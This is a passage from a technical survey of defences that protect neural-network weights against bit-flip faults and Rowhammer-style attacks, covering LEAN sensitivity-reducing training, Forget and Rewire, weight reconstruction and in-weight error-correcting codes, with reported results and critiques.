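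Jacobson and colleagues also found that networks are more accurate under noise when trained with more noise than they will encounter in use. At a noise level of 0.07, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 was 47.09% accurate after ordinary training, 59.39% after training at the same noise level and 61.36% after training at 0.08. Training at 0.08 lowered accuracy without noise from 79.31% to 77.05%. None of these tests involved bit flips, so they support the concern about large jumps only by analogy.

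There are few direct tests on bit flips, and researchers disagree about whether SAM helps. In the small MNIST network, Pranto and colleagues found 48.6% of weights vulnerable after SAM and 48.3% after ordinary training. Two other methods that reduce curvature, AdaHessian and HERO, lowered the share by at most about one point. But SAM also lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 points in that test, so its settings may have been poor. SAR, a method described in the *Journal of Systems Architecture*, uses SAM to make networks more robust to bit-flip errors.

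Other papers adapt SAM to faulty hardware. *SAMSON* (Mordido, Henwood and colleagues, 2022) scales the simulated weight change to each layer's range of weights, which also determines how much a bit flip changes a weight. *Memory Faults in Activation-sparse Quantized Deep Neural Networks* (2024) applies sharpness-aware training to quantized networks in which most of the signals between layers are zero, because memory faults left such networks up to 11.13% less accurate than ordinary quantized ones. *FAT-RABBIT* (Pourmehrani, Bahrami and colleagues, 2024) proposes a variant, M-SAM, for the large weight changes that bit flips cause.

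A stored binary weight either flips or stays as it is, so a small continuous change has no direct meaning. Tran's *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Directly on the Boolean Hypercube* therefore replaces the distance ρ with a maximum number of flipped bits. The method searches for a damaging set of flips within that limit and trains against it, much as AdvBET does for integer weights. Tran aims to improve accuracy on new data, so the method's value as a defence is still unknown.

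### Penalizing the sensitive tail

SAM and Hessian-aware training try to flatten the loss in general. The method that Rahaman and Bhunia call LEAN concentrates on the weights where a stored bit can do the most damage. It adds two penalties to the usual cross-entropy loss, one for each factor of sensitivity:

loss = cross-entropy + λ × (P_tail + 100 × P_range)

The range term, P_range, penalizes each layer for how far the absolute values of its weights exceed their 99th percentile. Shrinking these outliers reduces the flip step of every weight in the layer, just as clipping does. But unlike a fixed clipping limit, the threshold depends on the layer's own weights, and training can keep an outlier if shrinking it would raise the task loss more than it would lower the penalty.

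The tail term, P_tail, is the average sensitivity of the most sensitive 1% of weights:

P_tail = (1/k) × Σ |gᵢ| × Δᵢ, summed over the k weights in the tail

where gᵢ is the weight's gradient and Δᵢ is its sign-bit flip step. To reduce this term, training has to change the gradients themselves, so it needs their derivatives, which the Hessian contains. Let D be a table with the flip steps on its diagonal, and let σ be a vector with +1/k or −1/k for each weight in the tail, matching the sign of its gradient, and 0 for all other weights. The tail term is then σᵀDg, and its gradient is HDσ. A small training step of size η on this term alone changes it by about −ηλ‖HDσ‖². The tail's average sensitivity therefore falls, at least while the same weights stay in the tail and their gradients keep their signs.

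LEAN starts from a trained network and trains it for ten more epochs:

1. Before training, the program measures every weight's sensitivity and records the threshold that separates the top 1%.
2. At each training step, it computes the gradient of the cross-entropy loss and adds the gradient of the range term.
3. At every fourth step, it also finds the current top 1% of weights and adds the gradient of the tail term, multiplied by four to make up for the skipped steps.
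4. After training, it measures the sensitivities again and counts the weights above the original threshold.

The ten epochs take about 1.5 times as much computation as ordinary further training because the method computes second derivatives at every fourth step. On one workstation GPU, they took about nine minutes for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and one to three hours for networks on ImageNet. The owner needs access to the training data.

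The table shows the number of weights above the original threshold before and after LEAN. Rahaman and Bhunia used λ = 40, except for ResNet-18 (λ = 30) and VGG16 (λ = 100) on ImageNet.

| Data | Network | Tail before | Tail after | Reduction | Clean accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 112,000 | 13,000 | 9 times | 95.1%, 94.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 235,000 | 18,000 | 13 times | 95.0%, 94.8% |
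| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 147,000 | 16,000 | 9 times | 92.9%, 92.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 112,000 | 11,000 | 10 times | 77.2%, 77.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 237,000 | 31,000 | 8 times | 75.9%, 75.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG16 | 148,000 | 13,000 | 11 times | 72.3%, 72.3% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 117,000 | 19,000 | 6 times | 69.9%, 69.9% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 255,000 | 51,000 | 5 times | 80.7%, 80.5% |
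| ImageNet | VGG16 | 1,383,000 | 199,000 | 7 times | 73.4%, 73.3% |

The tail shrank by a factor of 5 to 13, and no network lost more than half a percentage point of accuracy. Most rows come from a single training run, so the small accuracy differences are uncertain. The tail was nearly the same size in three runs of the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, at 0.113% of the weights with a spread of 0.003 percentage points. Defining the tail as the top 0.5% or 2% during training also made almost no difference.

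LEAN can also run during the last ten epochs of ordinary training. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, is usually close to zero by then. With that schedule, the tail shrank only to 0.25–0.50% of the weights. When the rate was held at the level used for further training, the tail shrank to 0.04–0.14%, but accuracy fell by 0.1 to 0.7 points on five of the six networks and by 1.3 points on the sixth.

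### Real flips and gradient masking

A smaller tail shows only that the estimated sensitivities fell. Rahaman and Bhunia therefore repeated their test with real sign-bit flips on each retrained version of the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, again using the 1,000 top-ranked weights and 1,000 random ones. They averaged the rise in loss over the worst 100 weights they found. They also flipped the 1,000 weights most sensitive in the original network. The last column of the table gives the average flip step relative to the original network.

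| Training | Clean accuracy | Tail | Loss rise, worst 100 | Loss rise, original top 1,000 | Flip step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 95.1% | 1.00% | 0.031 | 0.0069 | 1.00 |
| Tail term only, λ = 40 | 94.5% | 0.87% | 0.030 | 0.0061 | 0.99 |
| Tail term only, λ = 400 | 94.1% | 0.35% | 0.031 | 0.0062 | 1.07 |
| Range term only | 95.1% | 0.13% | 0.012 | 0.0019 | 0.51 |
| Both terms (LEAN) | 94.9% | 0.11% | 0.009 | 0.0014 | 0.51 |
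| Penalty on all gradients | 94.5% | 0.64% | 0.026 | 0.0058 | 1.02 |

With both terms, the average damage from the worst 100 weights fell from 0.031 to 0.009, so LEAN makes real flips less harmful. Most of the improvement comes from the range term, which halves the average flip step without lowering accuracy. Adding the tail term reduces the worst damage by another quarter. Since the range term needs no second derivatives, a designer could use it alone and avoid most of the extra training computation.

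The tail term is misleading on its own. With λ = 400, the tail appears about three times smaller, but the worst flips do exactly as much damage as before. This is gradient masking, in which a gradient-based search misses weights that are still harmful to flip.

Masking is possible because the gradient gives the slope of the loss only at the weight's current value. Suppose the flip step is 1, the slope is 0.02 and the curvature is 0.02. The second-order formula gives a rise in loss of 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03. If training reduces the slope to 0.005 but increases the curvature to 0.05, the estimated sensitivity falls to a quarter, but the rise in loss is still 0.005 + 0.025 = 0.03. Reducing the flip step avoids this problem because the weight moves a shorter distance.

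Masking can also distort the results of an attack. Progressive bit search measures the true loss only for the bits with the largest gradients, so it can miss a masked weight. Rahaman and Bhunia ran the search on networks in which they treated every flip in the top bits of the most sensitive 1% of weights as corrected. After 300 flips, the network trained with the tail term alone at λ = 400 had 91% accuracy, compared with 77% for the one trained with the range term alone. But in the one-flip test, the worst weights in the tail-term network did more than twice as much damage as those in the range-term network. The search probably missed some of the most harmful bits, and a defender who relied on it would have picked the wrong network.

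The check with real flips is much stronger evidence, but it covered only a thousand random weights, about one in 11,000 in this network. If LEAN made a small group of previously harmless weights dangerous and also made them undetectable from the gradient, the check could miss them.

The last row of the table shows results for a more general penalty on the squared size of the whole gradient. It reduced the worst damage only from 0.031 to 0.026, and tripling its strength cut accuracy to 88% without reducing the worst damage further. Flattening the loss everywhere lowers accuracy by constraining weights that were never dangerous.

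### Why some weights stay sensitive

Raising λ shrinks the tail only up to a point. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the tail levelled off at about 0.1% of the weights from λ = 30 onwards. At λ = 100, ResNet-50 on ImageNet lost one percentage point of accuracy.

The range term can reduce a layer's flip step by at most the ratio of the layer's largest absolute weight to the 99th percentile of its absolute weights. To reduce the step further, it would have to shrink ordinary weights too. In the ResNet-18's first convolution, this ratio is 1.7, the lowest in the network. A weight in that layer whose sensitivity is more than 1.7 times the threshold therefore stays in the tail unless its gradient also falls. Every image passes through this layer, and Rahaman and Bhunia argue that training cannot lower its gradients without changing what the network computes.

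After LEAN, the first convolution kept 92% of its sensitive weights, while the deep layers had none left. Four-fifths of the 12,600 weights still in the tail were in the first convolution and the next group of layers. Hessian-aware training also had the least effect near the input. Since these early layers are small, protecting them with extra bits may be more efficient than trying to reduce their sensitivity through training.

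### What LEAN does not prevent

LEAN alone does not stop an attacker who can choose any bit. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, ten flips chosen by progressive bit search reduced accuracy to 81% with LEAN and 41% without it. After 25 flips, accuracy was 36% with LEAN and 11% without it, and after 50 flips both networks did no better than chance. LEAN is more useful as preparation for an error-correcting code, because fewer weights then need parity bits.

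The size of the tail also poorly predicts how many flips an unprotected network can withstand. A ResNet-18 trained with LEAN in its last ten epochs still had 0.40% of its weights in the tail, nearly four times the share in the network above, yet it kept 90% accuracy after 25 flips. These results come from single attack runs, which vary a great deal, but they suggest that counting sensitive weights cannot replace testing the network.

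Storing weights in fewer bits undoes much of the benefit. At 3 bits, a sign flip changes almost any weight by its full size or more, so nearly the whole network becomes sensitive. Rahaman and Bhunia used LEAN to build a mixed format that keeps the most sensitive weights at 8 bits and most of the others at 3. It stored an ImageNet ResNet-50 in an average of 3.29 bits per weight with 77.2% accuracy, compared with 80.7% at 8 bits. Most of the gain over a uniform 3-bit format came from giving sensitive weights more bits, and LEAN added only 0.4 points. The 3.29-bit average leaves out the map that records each weight's format, which would take about one more bit per weight even when compressed.

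LEAN is also weak against targeted attacks, particularly on datasets with many classes. Rahaman and Bhunia allowed the *T-BFA* attack 30 bit flips to make a network misclassify one class as another. LEAN lowered the attack's average success rate from 95.4% to 44.6% on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 and from 96.0% to 75.3% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, the rate stayed at 96.0% for ResNet-18 and fell only from 98.7% to 96.0% for ResNet-50. Such an attack can succeed by flipping bits in the few last-layer weights that belong to a single class. With 1,000 classes, those weights have little effect on the average loss, so LEAN does not rank them as sensitive. Rahaman and Bhunia suggest choosing which weights to protect by the most damage a flip could do for any target class, which would help an ordinary network just as much.

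## Rewiring and spreading important connections

Some weights stay sensitive even after training with LEAN, because the network's answers depend heavily on them. A designer can copy such a weight to an idle place in the same layer and divide its work between the copies, so that a flip in either one does about half the damage. This requires no retraining. Copying also changes which weights look important, so an attacker wastes many flips unless they know about the copies.

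### Forget and Rewire

In *Forget and Rewire* (2024), Nazari, Makrani and colleagues apply this idea to transformers with a method called FaR. Most of a transformer's computation happens in linear layers, where each neuron outputs a sum of inputs multiplied by weights. To find the fragile parts, Nazari and colleagues sampled 100 weights per layer of RoBERTa-large, a language model, and tested whether one bit flip could change the model's answer. Two kinds of linear layer were the most vulnerable, and normalization layers showed no vulnerability. Many neurons were almost inactive and had no visible effect on the answer. FaR uses the connections from these neurons as space for copies.

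Suppose a layer computes

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b

where the x values are inputs and b is a constant. The gradient of the loss for w₁ is x₁ times the gradient for y. Halving x₁ therefore halves the gradient for w₁, and with it the weight's sensitivity. But it also removes half of w₁'s contribution to y, so another connection has to supply the missing half. FaR arranges this as follows:

1. The program runs a batch of examples through the trained network, computes the gradient for every weight and picks the weight with the largest one.
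2. In the same layer, it looks for an input that is close to zero on nearly all the examples. Nazari and colleagues call the neuron that produces it a dead neuron.
3. It disconnects the dead neuron from the output that the important weight feeds, and overwrites the weight on that connection with a copy of the important weight.
4. It divides the important input by the number of copies and sends an equal share to each.
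5. It computes the gradients again and repeats the process until the network withstands a simulated attack or loses too much accuracy.

If an output has an important weight of 0.8 with an input of 2 and another weight of 0.3 with an input of 0, the two together contribute 0.8 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 = 1.6. FaR changes the 0.3 to 0.8 and gives each weight an input of 1, so they still contribute 0.8 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6.

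A sign-bit flip changes a weight from 0.8 to −0.48. In the original layer, the contribution becomes −0.48 × 2 = −0.96, an error of −2.56. In the rewired layer, it becomes −0.48 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.32, an error of −1.28. To cause the full error of −2.56, an attacker has to flip both copies.

Weight clipping encourages similar redundancy during training, whereas FaR adds it afterwards. FaR reduces the input that multiplies the flip step, but not the step itself, because the layer keeps its scale. With k copies, a flip in one causes 1/k of the original error.

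Each extra copy of a weight uses up one idle connection. If a tenth of a layer's connections are idle, the program can give one extra copy to a tenth of the weights, or five extra copies to a fiftieth of them.

The example assumes that the idle input is always zero. If it rose to 1.5 for an unusual image, the original layer would add 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45 to the output, which the rewired layer would omit. Rewiring too many connections therefore lowers accuracy. Nazari and colleagues found that the drop in accuracy depends on which examples the program uses to rank the weights, and that more varied examples reduce it. They warn that varied examples may also weaken the protection against attacks on particular classes.

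### Tests with three attackers

Nazari and colleagues trained three small image transformers, with 3 to 19 million weights, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They also used a ready-made ImageNet transformer with 87 million weights and a language model with 334 million, which they ran on Yelp reviews. They distinguish three attackers by what each one knows:

- The basic attacker has never heard of FaR and chooses flips on an equivalent network without it.
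- The expert knows about FaR and can compute gradients on the rewired network, but doesn't have its configuration, the list of rewired connections.
- The oracle has the configuration as well.

The next table gives examples of attacks by the first two attackers. For each dataset and attacker, the attacks with and without FaR lowered accuracy by about the same amount, roughly 32 points on MNIST, 36 on CIFAR-10 and 28 on CIFAR-100. The last column gives the share of the attacked weights that FaR had rewired.

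| Data | Attacker | Flips without FaR | Flips with FaR | Increase | Attacked weights rewired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | basic | 75 | 282 | 3.8 times | 97% |
| MNIST | expert | 38 | 99 | 2.6 times | 92% |
| CIFAR-10 | basic | 112 | 371 | 3.3 times | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | expert | 86 | 210 | 2.4 times | 82% |
| CIFAR-100 | basic | 108 | 562 | 5.2 times | 89% |
| CIFAR-100 | expert | 89 | 370 | 4.2 times | 78% |

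The basic attacker needs more flips than the expert even without FaR, presumably because choosing flips on a different network is less accurate. The fairest measure of what FaR adds is therefore the increase in flips each attacker needs, not the total.

An attacker who only wants to lower accuracy by 10% needs far fewer flips. Rewiring a tenth of the weights in each layer with FaR raised the average number needed from 13 to 46 on MNIST, from 15 to 51 on CIFAR-10 and from 19 to 58 on CIFAR-100. That is roughly three times as many flips, but 58 is still a small number.

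Nazari and colleagues also tested whether FaR still works after pruning, which removes unimportant connections and might leave no idle ones for the copies. After they pruned 20% of a CIFAR-100 network trained with dropout (switching off random neurons during training), the attack needed 17 flips without FaR and 56 with it. On the unpruned network, the attack needed 20 and 61, so pruning reduced the benefit only slightly.

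Against the oracle, FaR increased the number of flips needed for a 10% loss of accuracy by a factor of only 1.68, with 15% of the weights in each layer rewired and a division factor of 5. The division factor controls how many ways the program splits an important input, but Nazari and colleagues define it inconsistently. In one place a factor of 2 means two copies, and in another a factor of 1 means one copy besides the original, so a factor of 5 could mean five copies or six. The accuracy loss they report alongside the 1.68 is 1.83 points, but that is with only 10% of the weights rewired, so the loss at 15% is probably higher.

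All these tests used transformers. Nazari and colleagues left convolutional layers for future work, and other researchers have since tried FaR on a convolutional network.

### Hiding and sharing

FaR hides important weights by lowering their place in the gradient ranking. An attacker who relies on the old ranking then flips weights that matter less than they used to. FaR also splits a weight's work between two copies, so each flip does less damage. Only the hiding depends on secrecy, since an attacker who finds both copies still has to flip both.

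FaR forced the basic attacker to use up to about four times as many flips, and the oracle 1.68 times as many. If sharing accounts for the factor of 1.68, hiding accounts for a further factor of about 2.4. A defender who worries about a leak can count only on the 1.68, which on CIFAR-100 would raise the number of flips needed for a 10% loss from 19 to about 32.

Splitting an input five ways doesn't force an attacker to make five times as many flips, because the attacker can switch to weights that FaR has not split. Suppose flips in the four most sensitive weights raise the loss by 10, 6, 5 and 4, these effects simply add up, and the attacker needs to raise the loss by 16. The first two flips are enough. If FaR splits the top weight into two copies worth 5 each, the attacker needs three flips (6 + 5 + 5). Splitting it into five copies worth 2 each raises this only to four (6 + 5 + 4 + 2). In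 the tests, 77% of the weights that the oracle attacked had been through FaR, and the rest were unprotected.

Nazari and colleagues argue that an informed attacker cannot use the configuration effectively, because no single weight is critical any more. The 1.68 figure supports the weaker claim that the attack is harder but still possible. They also don't explain how their oracle uses the configuration to choose flips. A search that treats all copies of a weight as one target from the start might do better.

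They consider the oracle very rare, since obtaining the configuration would take exceptional access, such as that of a malicious cloud provider. However, an expert who can read the rewired weights could recover much of the configuration by searching for duplicates. Step 3 gives two weights of the same output identical values, which almost never happens by chance in 32-bit floating point. The search would be harder with 8-bit weights, because they have only 256 possible values and many match by chance.

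Hiding may still be useful for detecting attacks. After rewiring, previously unimportant weights move to the top of the ranking, and an attacker without the configuration is likely to target them. Nazari and colleagues suggest storing a checksum (a total that changes if the weights do) for these weights and replacing the layer with a clean copy when the total is wrong. An attacker who knows which weights the checksum covers can avoid them.

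Sharing does little against the worst flips in a floating-point network. If a flip multiplies a weight by 65,536, halving its input still leaves an enormous error. Nazari and colleagues exclude such attacks because they tend to produce invalid outputs that an operator would notice. Excluding them is reasonable if the attacker wants to stay hidden, but not if the attacker only wants to stop the network from working. FaR therefore makes more sense for quantized weights, or together with a method that limits how large a weight can become.

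### What FaR costs

The table gives the costs that Nazari and colleagues report for each network.

| Data | Weights | Accuracy lost | Extra storage | Extra inference time | Offline search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.2 million | 0.1 points | 2.7% | 0.0% | 9 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.6 million | 1.14 points | 3.3% | 0.3% | 22 hours |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.1 million | 1.35 points | 5.1% | 0.1% | 65 hours |
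| ImageNet | 86.6 million | 1.97 points | 9.3% | 2.5% | 184 hours |
| Yelp reviews | 334 million | 1.82 points | 8.9% | 1.1% | 237 hours |

The paper gives inconsistent figures for the increase in inference time. The highest value in its table is 2.5%, but its introduction gives up to 4.5% for rewiring 15% of the weights in each layer. On a Jetson Nano, the increase was 4 to 6%. It grows with the number of rewired weights and the division factor. Nazari and colleagues blame most of it on their Python code, which replaces the heavily optimized routines that normally run linear layers.

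The copies take no extra space because they overwrite existing weights. The extra storage holds the configuration, which records where each input goes. If the ImageNet network's weights take 32 bits each, this extra 9.3% is about 32 megabytes. That is a lot of memory to protect on a chip, though Nazari and colleagues describe the configuration as small enough to keep there securely. A flip in the configuration could also send an input to the wrong weight.

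FaR needs no retraining, but its search for connections to rewire is slow because it repeatedly recomputes gradients. On a machine with four consumer GPUs, the search took nearly eight days for the ImageNet network and almost ten for the language model. LEAN's further training took one to three hours for ImageNet networks, although those were convolutional and the GPU was different. FaR needs only enough data to rank the weights, not a full training setup, but it isn't obviously faster for someone who already has the data and setup to retrain.

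Heavy rewiring also made it easier to find adversarial inputs, images with small changes chosen to make a network misclassify them. Nazari and colleagues ran a standard gradient-based search for them on 100 images. With a little rewiring, the search took slightly more steps than on the original network. With more rewiring it took fewer, though the effect was weaker on the larger networks. The researchers suggest that the new connections help small disturbances spread. A designer who expects both bit-flip attacks and adversarial inputs would need to test for both before deciding how much to rewire.

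### FaRAccel

An ordinary linear layer runs as a single large matrix multiplication, which is fast. The software version of FaR can't run the whole layer this way because it has to duplicate inputs, divide them and fetch weights from scattered positions. *FaRAccel* (Nazari, Saber Latibari and colleagues, 2025) moves this work into a circuit on an FPGA, a chip whose logic engineers can reconfigure after manufacture.

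The circuit multiplies 32 pairs of numbers at a time. A small switch in front of each multiplier selects the original weight, a copied weight or zero, and a compact map sets the selection for each output. The program stores the copies already scaled, at half the weight for a two-way split and a third for a three-way split, so the circuit does no division while the network runs.

A block of 1,024 outputs takes 1,036 clock cycles without FaR. Setting the switches adds one cycle for each of the block's 32 rows, or about 3%. The controller can often set them while the previous row is finishing, which would avoid the delay. The next table gives the measured times with 15% of the weights rewired, relative to running without FaR.

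| Task | Software, two-way split | Software, three-way split | FaRAccel, either split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication alone | 1.42 | 1.61 | 1.03 |
| MNIST network | 1.06 | 1.07 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 network | 1.09 | 1.11 | 1.01 |
| CIFAR-100 network | 1.12 | 1.15 | 1.01 |

The 10 to 15 times improvement that Nazari and colleagues report is in the overhead, which falls from 15% to 1% on CIFAR-100. The whole network runs only about 12% faster than with software FaR. The software figures conflict with the earlier paper, which reported an overhead of 0.1% for a CIFAR-100 transformer of the same design, so the overhead of software FaR is worth measuring on the machine that will run it.

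FaR needs little extra hardware. It adds no multipliers and uses only 1 to 1.5 kilobytes of on-chip memory for the map and copies in use. The rest of a large network's map would probably have to sit in ordinary memory, where an attacker might read it or flip its bits. The controller checks the map before switching FaR on and falls back to the original layer if it finds an invalid entry, but this check would miss a flip that turns one valid entry into another. Nazari and colleagues claim better energy efficiency but give no energy measurements.

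The FaRAccel paper does not repeat the attacks on the new hardware, although two changes could affect its robustness. FaRAccel allows only two-way and three-way splits, while the factor of 1.68 against the oracle came from a division factor of 5. It also divides the weight instead of the input, which gives the same output only if no bit flips. In floating point, a sign flip turns a halved weight of 0.4 into −0.4, which is half the change from 0.8 to −0.8, so the protection remains. In an 8-bit layer with scale 0.01, a sign flip changes a stored 0.4 by 1.28, the same amount as a stored 0.8. With the full input of 2, the error is again −2.56, so sharing no longer helps. FaRAccel avoids this problem by using 16-bit floating point, but an integer version would have to divide the inputs.

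### Weight reconstruction

FaR divides a weight's function before any bit flips. Weight reconstruction, which Li, Rakin and colleagues proposed in 2020 for quantized networks, instead spreads the error across a small group of weights after a flip. Rotating a language model's weights also spreads large values over many positions.

A simplified version shows how spreading works. The computer takes a group of n weights, computes their average m and replaces each weight w with

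w′ = m + Q(w − m)

where Q rounds a difference to the nearest of a few allowed values. If a flip moves one weight by Δ, the average moves by only Δ/n. The flipped weight cannot end up farther from the average than the largest allowed value. The other weights usually round to the same differences as before, so they all shift by Δ/n together with the average.

Suppose a group has 32 weights, half of them 0.1 and half −0.1, and Q allows −0.1, 0 and 0.1. The average is 0, so reconstruction changes nothing. A sign flip then lowers one of the positive weights by 1.28, and the average falls to −0.04.

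| Weight | Before the flip | Stored after the flip | Reconstructed | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The flipped weight | 0.1 | −1.18 | −0.14 | −0.24 |
| Each of the other 15 positive weights | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.06 | −0.04 |
| Each of the 16 negative weights | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.14 | −0.04 |

The errors add up to −1.48, slightly larger in magnitude than the original −1.28, so spreading doesn't remove the error. Spreading helps because attackers choose weights with large gradients, and those weights tend to have large inputs. If the flipped weight has an input of 2 and the others have inputs of 0.2, the error in the output falls from −2.56 to about −0.73. If every input were 2, the error would grow to −2.96.

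Real weights don't fit the allowed values as neatly as in this example, so reconstruction changes the network even when no bits have flipped. Allowing more values reduces that change but means a flip can do more damage. Reconstruction also requires extra arithmetic. *DNN-Defender* (2023), a proposal to protect weights by swapping rows inside the memory chip, lists weight reconstruction among software defences that need training that takes a lot of computation or that reduce performance.

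Li reports that a network with weight reconstruction kept 60% accuracy on ImageNet after five rounds of progressive bit search, while the unprotected network fell below 1%. But five rounds is a short attack compared with the FaR tests, which used up to several hundred flips.

*Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* tested Li's published code against a backdoor attack on ResNet-32. When the attacker did not know about the defence, reconstruction cut the attack's success rate from 91.46% to 32.89%. An attacker who accounted for reconstruction when choosing the flips succeeded 94.04% of the time, and the network still classified 89.51% of ordinary images correctly.

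Most of the protection in this test therefore came from the attacker not knowing about the defense. Reconstruction still spread the error from each flip, but the informed attacker could choose flips that together produced the backdoor even after spreading. The success rate does not show whether this took more flips than on an unprotected network, so spreading the error may still have made the attack somewhat harder. Nazari and colleagues tested FaR only against attacks that lower overall accuracy, and an informed backdoor attacker might get around it in the same way.

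## Error-correcting bits stored inside the weights

An error-correcting code restores a flipped bit exactly, provided that few enough of the bits around it have also flipped, whereas rewiring and reconstruction only make the flip less harmful. To make this correction possible, the computer calculates extra bits, called parity bits, from the data before storing it. Parity bits normally take up extra memory, but trained weights contain bits that carry little or no information, and several methods store the parity bits in their place.

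### How a code finds a flipped bit

A small Hamming code protects four data bits with three parity bits, forming a seven-bit codeword. In a Hamming code of any size, parity bits occupy positions 1, 2, 4 and further powers of two, and each data bit counts towards the parity bits whose positions add up to its own (Raji, Zaree and Soroush, 2025, *An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs*). For example, the data bit at position 6 counts towards parity bits 2 and 4. The computer sets each parity bit so that it and the data bits that count towards it contain an even number of 1s.

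The table shows the codeword for the data 1011, before and after a flip at position 6.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | parity | parity | data | parity | data | data | data |
| Stored | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After the flip | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When the computer reads the damaged codeword, group 1 (positions 1, 3, 5 and 7) still has an even number of 1s, but group 2 (positions 2, 3, 6 and 7) and group 4 (positions 4 to 7) each have an odd number. Since 2 + 4 = 6, the computer flips position 6 back.

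This code cannot correct two flips. If positions 3 and 6 both flip, groups 1 and 4 fail, so the computer flips position 5 and adds a third error. One more parity bit, covering the whole codeword, prevents this mistake. A single flip makes the total number of 1s odd, but two flips leave it even, so when some groups fail and the total is even, the computer can detect that two bits have flipped but cannot locate them. A code with this extra bit is called a SEC-DED code, because it corrects single errors and detects double ones.

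Three flips can still leave errors in the data. If positions 3, 5 and 6 flip, each group contains exactly two of the flips, so all three groups look correct and only the total is odd. The computer then treats the extra parity bit as the one that flipped and accepts three wrong data bits. With other sets of three, it changes a bit that was right.

### Ordinary error-correcting memory

The usual memory code adds 8 parity bits to every 64 data bits. Seven locate an error, and the eighth checks the parity of the whole codeword. The code takes 12.5% more storage and needs circuits to calculate and check the parity.

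After detecting two flips, a computer can reload the data from a clean copy, if it has one. Raji and colleagues suggest setting the damaged weight to zero instead, which harms the network less than a very large wrong value would. Their scheme gives each 16-bit weight its own parity bits and adds 47.5% to the circuit area. At a bit error rate of 10%, they report accuracy more than 300% higher than with the code alone. They tested only a small digit classifier with about 81,000 weights, and limited some tests to the cases the method can handle, at most two flips per weight.

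The standard code works less well at higher bit error rates. About one codeword in 410 has two or more flips at a rate of 0.1%, compared with about one in six at 1%. *RangeGuard* warns that errors of several bits are no longer rare as memory chips become denser.

Correcting one bit per codeword protects well against an attacker who doesn't know about the code. The 13 flips that ruined ResNet-18 on ImageNet would mostly fall in different codewords, since the network fills nearly 1.5 million of them, and the code would undo each one. To change the weights undetected, an attacker would have to flip at least three bits in the same 72-bit codeword, which is difficult with Rowhammer if the bits it can flip are far apart.

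### Parity in a redundant bit

*In-Place Zero-Space Memory Protection for CNN* (Guan, Ning and colleagues, 2019) shows how to store the parity bits of a SEC-DED code inside 8-bit weights. In two's complement, the second bit of any 8-bit integer from −64 to 63 repeats the sign bit. For example, 5 is 00000101 and −40 is 11011000. The computer can therefore store a parity bit in that position and later restore the original bit by copying the sign bit.

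In nine ImageNet classifiers, more than 99% of the weights were small enough to free one bit each. In a block of eight weights, seven small ones free seven of the 64 bits and leave 57 for data. A SEC-DED code for 57 data bits needs exactly seven parity bits. The eighth weight can take any value. One block could look like this, with p₁ to p₇ as the parity bits.

| Weight | Original bits | Stored bits |
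|---|---|---|
| 5 | 00000101 | 0 p₁ 000101 |
| −3 | 11111101 | 1 p₂ 111101 |
| 12 | 00001100 | 0 p₃ 001100 |
| −40 | 11011000 | 1 p₄ 011000 |
| 0 | 00000000 | 0 p₅ 000000 |
| 63 | 00111111 | 0 p₆ 111111 |
| −17 | 11101111 | 1 p₇ 101111 |
| 90 | 01011010 | 01011010 |

When the computer reads the block, it collects the seven parity bits, corrects a single flip anywhere in the 64 bits, and then copies each small weight's sign into its second bit. This requires rewiring the error-correction hardware, but Guan and colleagues expect the rewired hardware to be no slower than the ordinary kind.

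In an ordinary trained network, the few large weights can be anywhere in a block. Recording their positions would take up space, so Guan and colleagues retrain the network until large weights occur only in the eighth place of each block. For each batch of images, they take an ordinary training step for a quantized network, then clip the weights in the first seven places to the range −64 to 63. A more elaborate optimization method failed because it did not reduce the number of large weights in the first seven places, and clipping them at the end lowered accuracy sharply.

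Most of the networks recovered their accuracy within a few thousand batches. SqueezeNet, a small network for mobile devices, fell from 57.01% to 11.54% accuracy after the first step and recovered to 57.11% in about four epochs. VGG16 took 20 epochs and ended at 71.50%, compared with 71.51% before.

The next table shows the accuracy lost when one bit in a thousand is flipped at random. The method in the second row uses one parity bit per weight to detect errors and sets any weight with a detected error to zero.

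| Protection | Extra storage | VGG16 | ResNet-18 | SqueezeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 21.93% | 72.96% | 64.83% |
| One parity bit per weight | 12.5% | 1.04% | 4.35% | 8.16% |
| Ordinary SEC-DED | 12.5% | 0.96% | 2.80% | 5.37% |
| In-place SEC-DED | 0 | 0.93% | 2.96% | 5.19% |

These losses may be shares of the original accuracy. They cannot be percentage points of the accuracies given earlier, because ResNet-18 started at 69.07% and its reported loss is 72.96. Whatever the unit, the in-place code protects accuracy as well as ordinary error-correcting memory does, without the extra storage. At one flip in 10,000, none of the three networks lost more than 0.4% with either code.

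Like any SEC-DED code, the method cannot correct two or more flips in the same block. Correcting more flips requires more parity bits, but an 8-bit weight between −64 and 63 has only one redundant bit. Networks with 4-bit weights have even less room for parity bits.

### Value-aware parity insertion and E3-CODE

Later methods overwrite bits that do carry some information but matter little to the network. *Value-aware Parity Insertion ECC for Fault-tolerant Deep Neural Network* (Lee and Yang, 2022) proposes inserting parity into each weight in a way that depends on the weight's value. E3-CODE (Kamineni, Rahaman and colleagues, 2026) also places parity inside the weights and treats every layer alike; E3-CODE-H is a stronger variant. *Repair Brain Damage* (2026) uses a code that works on real numbers instead of bits.

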